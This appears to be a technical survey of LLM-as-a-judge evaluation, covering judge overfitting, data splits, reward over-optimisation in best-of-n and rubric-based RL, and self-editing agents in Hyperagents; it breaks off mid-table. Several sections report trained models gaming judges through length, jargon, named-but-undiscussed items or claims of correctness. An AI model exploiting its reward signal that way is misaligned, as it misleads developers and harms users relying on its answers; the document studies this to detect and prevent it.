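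Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on image classifiers that use a written description of each category. They built the descriptions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, keeping whichever token most improved training accuracy. On a large dataset with ten categories, the error was 2.3% on training images and 2.8% on new ones, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 6.3% on new images. When they replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, which suggests that the descriptions could not memorise the random labels.

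Judges usually have far fewer labels. The table applies the formula to three prompts, with $\delta = 0.05$, and gives the largest rise in error that the bound allows. The probabilities of the two questions come from *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025). The rubric is hypothetical, with an assumed language-model probability of about one in seven for each token.

| Prompt | $-\log P$ | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
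|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 17 | 37 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| A detailed question about hate speech | 83 | 68 points | 22 points | 7 points |
| A rubric of 500 tokens | 1,000 | No guarantee | 71 points | 23 points |

With 100 labels, the bound guarantees very little even for a four-word question, and nothing for a full rubric. It is a worst case, so real losses may be much smaller, but small samples did cause overfitting in practice. When Akinwande and colleagues used only 20 images for each of ten categories, the error was 2.0% on the training images and 13.8% on new ones. A hundred accept-or-reject labels are also easy to memorise, because they amount to only 100 bits, or 13 characters of ordinary text. A rubric of several hundred words has room for them and for enough details to recognise many of the papers.

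Madras and colleagues studied a case closer to judging. They searched for a question that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash match people's labels for hate speech, using at most a few hundred comments. When they searched for accuracy alone, they got the detailed question in the table. Its error was 8.7% on the training comments and 14.1% on the test set, hardly better than the 14.5% of a question they had written by hand. When they also penalised improbable wording, they got "Is this hate speech?", which had an error of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on the test set. The confidence intervals for the test errors all overlap, so the short question may not be better, but the detailed question's lead in training was clearly a poor guide to how the two would compare on the test set.

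### Judges that fail outside their training format

A judge can do well on new items from the same dataset and still fail when the task changes slightly. An ordinary held-out split misses this failure, which is related to overfitting to the labels but is not strictly overfitting, because the judge does match new labels of the same kind.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four existing judges in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Each was an open model fine-tuned, or trained further, on example verdicts, which for three of the judges came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead of people. One judge, Prometheus, had learned to grade single answers. On its own test set, its grades correlated with the labels at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose between two answers from another judge's test set, it was right only 25% of the time. Grading each answer separately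 and comparing the grades raised this to 54%, still far below GPT-4's 84%.

The four judges had also learned shortcuts. On one set of pairs in which the worse answer was more polished, they picked the better answer 17% to 23% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. Changing the judges' instructions also had little effect. Another of the judges, Auto-J, detected toxic content with 87.4% accuracy when Huang and colleagues adapted its prompt to toxicity and 87.7% when they kept the general prompt. They concluded that fine-tuning had turned a general model into a "task-specific classifier".

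Those judges used models from 2023, but a newer and stronger base model has not removed the problem. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images, some of them about safety. They then asked it to choose the safer of two images. The scores are macro F1, out of 100:

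| Judge | One image at a time | Choosing between two images |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct label, while in reinforcement learning it wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward if its final verdict matched the label. Both versions learned from the same collection of datasets, so the labels alone did not cause the collapse. Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning taught the model the underlying criteria. They may be right, but the written reasoning could account for much of the benefit, and they did not test its effect separately from that of reinforcement learning.

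A larger model may be more vulnerable to overfitting. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter judge improved its scores both on its training domain and on a different benchmark. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version improved its scores on the training domain but lowered them on the other benchmark. One explanation is that the larger model had more general skill to lose.

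### Standards that change during grading

The labels may follow more than one standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners as they graded language-model outputs to build automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade, but worked them out partly by grading. They added criteria when they met unexpected kinds of fault, and reinterpreted old ones as they saw more outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

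Suppose someone grades 200 summaries and starts to treat a missing caveat as a fault after the 120th, but doesn't regrade the earlier ones. If the labels are split at random, about 60% of those in each part will follow the old standard. A judge fitted to that standard will ignore missing caveats and score higher on validation than one that penalises them, as the grader now does.

More labels of the same mixture won't fix this. Once the criteria have settled, the grader can regrade a sample of the early items, and then the rest of them if many verdicts change. Recording the order of grading lets a developer check whether the judge agrees better with the early labels than with the late ones.

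### When a random split misleads

A random split works when each item is separate from the others, but solutions to the same problem are related. For their mathematics grader, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 solutions at random for each split from IMO-GradingBench, which covers at most 30 problems. Each problem has about 33 solutions, so the chance that none of them is in the training split is roughly $0.9^{33}$, or 3%. About 97% of the test solutions are therefore for problems that also appear in the training split used by the grader's editor.

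That overlap allows the editor to write rules that help only on those problems. For example, if most failed solutions to one problem assume that a certain function is linear, the editor might add a rule to check for that assumption. The rule would raise the validation and test scores as well, since the same problem appears in all three splits, but it wouldn't help with the new problems in next year's olympiad.

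Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They fine-tuned three models to choose which of two answers was correct, mostly for mathematics and general-knowledge questions with known solutions. They then tested the judges on new answers to the training questions and on answers to new questions. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new questions, and the largest of the three models lost the most. Fine-tuning can store more about each question than a rewritten prompt can, so an evolved grader may lose less.

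The remedy is to split by problem, so that all the solutions to one problem go into the same split. Quinn and colleagues did the equivalent by keeping every run of a task together. This makes the scores less precise, because with 30 problems each split would contain only ten, and a judge's measured accuracy would depend heavily on which ten. Paper collections need similar care, because authors often revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. One version may then be in the training split and another in the test split, possibly with the opposite decision.

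Splitting by item or by problem does not help if the base model's training data revealed the outcomes. Conferences publish their decisions, and a language model's original training data may include them, or later articles praising an accepted paper. The model can then rely on memorised information about a paper instead of assessing it. Every part of a random split will contain such papers, so the test score will be too high, with no visible sign of a problem. An edit that makes the model rely more on memorised information will also look like an improvement. The prompt bound fails too, because it assumes that the frozen model was never trained on the labelled data.

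In the paper-review experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the papers were read by GPT-4o, which first came out in May 2024. Two of the four conferences had not yet announced their decisions, so it had probably memorized outcomes only from the earlier two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which edited the judge's code, came out after all four had announced theirs. A developer can test whether memorized outcomes raise a model's accuracy by comparing its accuracy on papers decided before and after its training data ends. The o4-mini reviewer of Yamada and colleagues did only slightly worse on the 2025 papers than on the older ones, so memorization seems to have added little to its accuracy, though the papers and the conference's standards may also have changed.

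A split by date builds in this check. The developer builds the judge on older papers, chooses between versions on more recent ones, and tests the chosen version on papers decided after the training cutoff of every model involved. A split by date also shows how well a judge works on new kinds of work. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, every judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 points.

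A judge may do worse on later papers for reasons other than overfitting. The topics may have changed, the papers may be harder to judge, or the conference may have accepted a different share of them. If the judge also does worse on papers from the same years as its training set that were not in it, overfitting is the more likely cause. If it does worse only on later papers, the developer should suspect that the judge remembers earlier papers or that the field has changed, and needs recent labels to refit the judge.

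## What happens when a judge becomes the objective

Even a split by date tests a judge only on work whose writers were not trying to score well with the judge. Once a developer uses the judge's scores to select outputs or train a model, the outputs shift towards whatever the judge rates too highly. This over-optimisation is also called reward hacking.

### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model has only three possible answers to a prompt:

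| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model writes it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge's score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

True acceptability makes up 60% of the judge's score. The other 40% comes from an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of, so C gets the highest score even though it is the worst answer.

An ordinary accuracy test would make this judge look good. If people compare pairs of different answers drawn from the model, about 92% of the pairs will consist of A and B, which the judge ranks correctly. It misranks only the remaining 8%, all of which include C.

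Now suppose the developer uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. C wins whenever it appears, and it appears more often as $n$ grows:

| Answers written | C is chosen | Mean judge's score | Mean true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
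| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selection helps at first because it filters out B. True acceptability peaks at four answers and later falls well below its starting point, while the judge's score keeps rising. Gans works through the example with reinforcement learning instead of selection. As the optimisation gets stronger, the model eventually writes C every time, and mean acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

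Some errors are less harmful than this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise alone makes the gains smaller than they look. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

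$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is really one point better, on average, so quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must get worse as outputs become more extreme. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge that was trained on answers among which the longer ones were better, and that keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, similarly explains that strong optimisation leads to kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

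The direction of a judge's errors also matters, although percentage agreement counts both kinds equally. If a judge underrates some good answers, the developer loses them, whereas optimisation will steer the system towards bad answers that the judge overrates.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. They tracked the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the optimised model writes exactly as the starting model does and grows as its outputs become less typical of the starting model. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true reward relative to the starting model followed

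$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at the start, and $b$ sets how fast the judge's errors reduce that gain. Both constants depend on the judge and differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The true reward peaks where $a - 2bd = 0$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$ and a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt.

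| Samples per prompt | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is very flat, so a developer who stops at 100 samples already has 94% of the largest possible gain, with a fourteenth of the samples needed to reach the peak. Best-of-n sampling is also unlikely to do serious damage with these values, because bringing quality back down to its starting level would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no similar limit, because each training step builds on the last. In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

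Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The evidence for the exact shape of the other curve is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that curve's formula to methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the chatbots' win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula.

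Better judges could withstand more optimisation. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and more training comparisons generally helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both models' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

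The "true" reward in these experiments was itself a model. Asking people to rate outputs at every point on the curves would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels used to train smaller reward models. The experiments therefore show what happens when one model imperfectly imitates another, but not the effect of any gap between the labels and what people want. The reward models also came from the same family and may have shared some mistakes, which would hide part of the problem.

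### Essays revised against a judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise each of 23 college application essays five times, and paid people to rate the outputs. A second copy of the same model acted as the judge, scoring each version from 1 to 10 on a rubric and suggesting improvements. Neither copy's weights changed, so all the optimisation came from the judge's feedback.

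Three people with a background in the humanities graded each version using the same rubric. No grader saw two versions of the same essay from one series of revisions. With GPT-3.5 as writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human graders and the judge clearly agreed on only one of the four criteria, grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were rising by the end.

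Pan and colleagues also gave each essay to a fresh copy of the judge, without the earlier drafts or feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge were given different amounts of the revision history. The gap therefore came from the shared conversation, which had changed how the judge graded, and not from a permanent weakness in GPT-3.5 as a judge of essays. A simple remedy is to score every draft with a fresh copy of the judge that is not given the other drafts.

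Revising against a judge can also work, as it did for the research papers in the APRES experiment. Both results are consistent with a curve that rises before it falls, but neither experiment ran long enough with enough human ratings to trace the whole curve.

### Reinforcement learning from rubrics

In the most common recent approach, each training prompt comes with a list of criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The training algorithm, usually Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

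*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. Sonnet's score then fell from 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

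Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without making one fall as the other rose. They accept that Sonnet's errors might change as the model's style changes.

Such a decline can have at least three causes. One is that the judge misapplies the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against GPT-4o-mini and against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini in medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting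 an answer that met only part of a criterion or crediting a point that the answer only implied.

Another cause is that the rubric leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored higher for completeness (by 1.07 points) but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (by 1.10) and especially conciseness (by 2.91). In the rubrics they analysed, about 90% of the weight was for containing something, and less than 9% was for being correct or for leaving something out.

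*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar trade-off within rubrics. As the total score rose, the scores for some aspects of quality fell, partly because training favoured the aspects that had the most criteria.

The third cause is that when a rubric simply adds up points, a model can miss the one decision that matters, such as sending a patient to hospital, and make up the loss with easy advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, but shortening them by 42% did not help.

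Grouping the criteria did help. An answer then earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. The study's full method, which also cancels a group's points for certain serious faults, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing the other score, but 36.8 was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The damage was not universal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also asked two judges to compare trained and untrained models' answers without any rubric. The table gives how often each judge preferred the untrained model:

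| Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated writing and dialogue as better after training. In science, their verdicts were almost opposite, so a researcher who used only one judge as the standard could have reported either a great success or a serious failure. All these experiments share this weakness because they used models instead of people to measure true quality. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check covered single criteria, not overall preferences.

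In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a legal model using a simple formula instead of an AI judge. The formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions, scored against an answer key, fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of its responses had grown so long that the length limit cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. The model answered only about 35 questions, and it was right on 65.7% of those, compared with 55.6% of the questions it answered before training. It may not have become worse at law, and a developer who saw only the accuracy figure would have misdiagnosed the problem.

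### What accuracy on human labels leaves open

More accurate judges do tend to produce better models. Gao and colleagues expected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs point the same way:

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected | Change in overall quality (seven-point scale) |
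|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21% | −0.95 |

Using a judge with nine points higher agreement more than halved the harm. Still, a developer who knew only that GPT-OSS-120B was 92% accurate would probably have expected training to improve the answers, but the panel thought they got worse. The agreement figure came from answers written by the untrained model. It also measured whether the judge applied the rubric correctly, and a judge can apply a rubric perfectly even if the rubric omits half of what matters. This second problem did not arise with Gao and colleagues' reward models, because the model that supplied their labels also defined true quality. That may be why loss on held-out comparisons was a better guide in their experiments.

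Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge can tell good answers apart. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often this happens, separately from the judge's accuracy. Late in one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups. The rubric could no longer separate the answers in those groups, although other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, still could. Some high marks were also undeserved, because the judge had credited answers for claiming to be correct. Scores fell when the prompt was revised to require the judge to quote the passage that met each criterion.

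Developers can test what a judge rewards before training begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could have predicted from these figures what training would do. This method depends on someone thinking of the right edits.

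A more general test is to let the judge choose answers and then have people grade its choices. In Gans's example, a random sample of 100 answers would contain about two copies of C, which a tester could easily overlook. If the judge instead picked the best answer from each of ten sets of 100, about nine of its ten picks would be C, so having people grade those ten would reveal more than having them grade 100 random answers.

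### Ensembles

An ensemble usually averages the scores of a panel of judges, but the mistakes they share limit the benefit. Suppose that quality and one judge's random error have equal variance, so that half of any gain in the score is real. Averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, and 80% of the gain is then real. If the judges share half of their error variance, only 62% of the gain is real, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 67%. An optimiser can also exploit a bias that all the judges have, such as a preference for long answers, as easily as it could exploit that bias in a single judge.

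Studies of reward models are consistent with this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites ensembles as a way to reduce over-optimisation. The title of a 2023 paper it references says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

Yang and colleagues measured a cheaper relative of the ensemble. At each training step, their method ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria in a rubric, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion doesn't pay off every time. The stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, were:

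| | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half ignored | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half ignored | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring half the criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, an ordinary run stopped at its peak would have scored ten points higher than the late average of the run with half the criteria ignored. The same judge graded every criterion throughout, so the method offers less protection against a mistake the judge makes on all of them.

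### Limits on drift

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model and to the kinds of output the judge was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty raised the judge's score at a given KL divergence but not the true reward. The effect was like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

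Later results with penalties are no more encouraging. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, increasing the penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model collapsed despite a small penalty.

A limit still has to be set somewhere, and Aouad and colleagues worked out how it should depend on the amount of human data. In their theoretical model, a reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the KL divergence is at most $K$ and true quality has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

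$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses. The best of $k$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect choice among $k$ known responses can gain only about that much. Letting the model drift beyond that point adds risk with no possible benefit.

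The limit on KL divergence should therefore grow very slowly with the data, by only about 2.3 units for ten times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the highest true reward they could reach rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but one in $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Their "true" reward again came from a model, this one with 70 billion parameters. In practice a developer doesn't know $p$, so they can use the formula to adjust a limit as data accumulates but not to choose the initial limit.

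### Early stopping

Stopping training at the right time would have prevented much of the damage in these experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini performed best on HealthBench at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. In Yang and colleagues' science run, stopping at the peak would have avoided a loss of more than 20 points. It is hard to know when the peak has passed, and the training judge's score doesn't help, because in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs it was highest at or very near the end.

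Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what rubrics reward, the two probabilities move closer together. Under the weak judge, this convergence stopped or reversed midway through training. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The panel consisted of models, so nobody has yet shown that the signal marks the point at which people would stop training.

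The most direct method is to have people grade a sample of outputs at regular checkpoints and stop when their grades fall. The number of answers they must grade depends on how fast quality is falling. Suppose graders mark each answer as acceptable or not, and the developer treats a fall as real only if it is at least two standard errors. Detecting a drop from 67.5% to 46%, as in the science run, would take about 40 graded answers per checkpoint. Detecting a drop from 31.2% to 28.2%, as in the medical run, would take about 1,850. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints would reduce these numbers somewhat, but if each grade takes an expert an hour, few developers could afford to detect the slower decline.

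## How validation scores choose parents in an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search repeatedly chooses which version of a program to build on. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy on a validation split to make this choice for their paper judge and mathematics grader. The human labels already existed, so the only extra work was running each judge on another 100 items.

### From the Darwin Gödel Machine to Hyperagents

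Their design extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent improves itself by editing its own code. Each new version attempts a set of coding tasks and joins an archive of earlier versions. Editing code is a coding task, so a version that solves more tasks should also be better at improving itself.

Before each edit, that system gives a language model a fixed, hand-written prompt containing the agent's code, the record of one task and the results of the official tests. The model then proposes one general improvement, written as a job for a software engineer. The prompt is suited only to coding. When Zhang and colleagues applied the system to paper review without changing the prompt, its median test accuracy over five runs was 0, compared with 0.590 with a prompt rewritten for the new tasks.

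*Hyperagents* makes this step editable too. Each program in the archive has a task agent, which does the judging, and a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent was given only the location of the code and earlier results, and the number of iterations left. Later meta agents added tools for comparing scores across generations, a file of notes, and a check for judges that gave nearly every paper the same verdict. This check once flagged a judge that accepted 99% of papers and had an accuracy of 49%. After the correction, its accuracy rose to 63%.

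### One iteration

The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* describes a cycle that works as follows for the paper judge:

1. The selection rule draws one or more parents from the archive, using their validation scores.
2. Each parent's meta agent reads the code and the results of earlier judges on the training papers, then edits a copy of its own program.
3. The new judge, the child, assesses ten training papers. If it gets none right, the evaluation stops and all the remaining papers count as wrong.
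4. Otherwise, the child assesses the full training and validation splits.
5. If the child's code runs, the child joins the archive with its score.

After the last iteration, the judge with the highest validation accuracy assesses the 100 test papers. The earlier steps never use these papers.

The ten-paper screen is easy to pass. Random guessing with 50% accuracy would get at least one paper right 99.9% of the time, so the screen mostly removes judges whose answers are in the wrong format.

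According to the notes from one run, the judge in generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and had an accuracy of only 52%. The meta agent attributed this to the previous edit, which had introduced phrases such as "critical yet fair". Aiming for an accuracy of 62% to 64%, the meta agent then added specific grounds for rejection and told the judge to reject borderline papers unless the contribution was clearly valuable. Because this edit responded to overall rates rather than individual papers, it left less room for memorising labels.

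The meta agent may have seen each judge's overall validation accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe only the training results as feedback for the agent, but their pseudocode gives it the whole archive, including the scores.

The coding and robotics tasks had no validation split, so training scores chose the parents there:

| Task | Training | Validation | Test | Score used to choose parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
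| Paper review | 100 | 100 | 100 | Validation |
| Proof grading | 100 | 100 | 100 | Validation |
| Coding | 60 | None | 165 | Training |
| Robotics | 6 | None | 6 | Training |

The robotics numbers are counts of repeated attempts at a single task. In training, the program writes a reward function that teaches a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. In the test, it writes a reward function that teaches the robot to raise its body as high as possible. This tests whether the program can handle a new task, which a validation split of more walking attempts would not have measured.

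### The rule for choosing parents

Each program $i$ in the archive has a score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ children whose code ran. Its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma\big(10(\alpha_i - \bar{\alpha})\big)}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the mean of the three highest scores in the archive and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of drawing a program is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

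Suppose the archive holds three judges without children. Judge A has a training accuracy of 0.78, but only 0.60 on the validation papers, so it has probably overfitted its training labels. The table compares the two scores as a basis for selection:

| Judge | Training accuracy | Chance using training scores | Validation accuracy | Chance using validation scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 46% | 0.60 | 28% |
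| B | 0.68 | 30% | 0.66 | 38% |
| C | 0.64 | 24% | 0.63 | 33% |

If the search uses training scores, the mean is 0.70, so A's weight is $\sigma(10 \times 0.08) = 0.69$. The three weights add up to 1.49, which gives A a 46% chance of being chosen as a parent. If the search uses validation scores instead, the mean is 0.63 and A's weight falls to $\sigma(10 \times -0.03) = 0.43$. The weights then total 1.50, so A's chance drops to 28%.

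Validation scores make A a less likely parent but don't exclude it. The rule is deliberately lenient so that the search keeps exploring. A judge that scored 0 would have a weight of only 0.002 in this archive, so the search could choose it as a parent but almost never would. The choice of the final judge is much stricter. If the search ended with these three judges, training scores would select A and validation scores would select B.

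Dividing by $1 + n_i$ steers the search towards programs it has not yet tried to improve. Once B has one child, its weight halves and its chance falls from 38% to 24%, below A's. These figures ignore the child, which would also compete for selection. A judge with a child has a weight below 0.5 however accurate it is, while a childless judge that scores at the mean of the top three has a weight of exactly 0.5.

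The program may not have used the published formula. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the released *Hyperagents* code and reports keeping its selection rule, but the formula it gives is different. It multiplies the same S-shaped term by $\exp[-(n_i/8)^3]$ instead of dividing it by $1 + n_i$. With this formula, a first child reduces a parent's weight by 0.2% instead of 50%, and four children reduce it by 12% instead of 80%. A search using it would return to its best judges much more often. The two formulas agree when no judge has children, so the figures in the table hold for both.

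In the main experiment, each program had to review papers and design robot rewards, and its score was the average of its validation accuracy on papers and its training score on robotics. If A, B and C did equally well at robotics, averaging would halve the differences between their scores. Switching from training to validation papers would then lower A's chance of being chosen from 40% to 31%. A program that failed the initial screen on one task was not fully evaluated on either, so the search could discard a good paper judge because its robot code did not run.

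### Results for paper review

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 iterations. The baseline was a fixed reviewer prompt from the second version of the AI Scientist.

| Method | Median test accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents* | 0.710 | 0.590–0.750 |
| Fixed reviewer prompt | 0.630 | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised | 0.590 | 0.570–0.650 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0–0.510 |
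| *Hyperagents* with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| *Hyperagents* without an archive | 0.0 | 0.0–0.560 |

The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the five runs. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the median extends from the worst run to the best. At least one evolved judge was therefore less accurate than the fixed prompt, which scored 0.630. The interval also excludes the uncertainty from testing on only 100 papers, which is about nine points either way at an accuracy of 0.710. The lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant.

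The zeros exaggerate how much the search improved the judging. The initial program also scored 0.0, but only because its answers were in the wrong format. The underlying model, GPT-4o, would probably have done at least as well as random guessing if the evaluator could have read its verdicts. The logged acceptance and error rates imply that the conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so random guessing would score about 0.50. The search improved on that by about 20 points.

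The archive seems to have helped. Without it, each child replaced its parent even if the child was worse, and most runs never learned to produce readable verdicts. With an archive, the search could return to an earlier program after a bad edit. The ancestors of the best judges often included programs that scored lower than their own parents.

In one run, the judge in generation 39 was instructed to be "rigorous and critical". By generation 54, the meta agent had found this kind of instruction unreliable and replaced it with two stages, in which the judge first listed weaknesses and then applied fixed rules. The best judge from the experiment had instructions to accept a paper only if it met all of seven conditions, and to reject it when in doubt.

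### Results for proof grading

For proof grading, Zhang and colleagues started one search from ProofAutoGrader, the hand-written grader of Luong and colleagues. They paired it with a meta agent evolved on paper review and robotics. After 200 iterations, they tested the grader with the best validation score:

| Solutions | ProofAutoGrader | Evolved grader |
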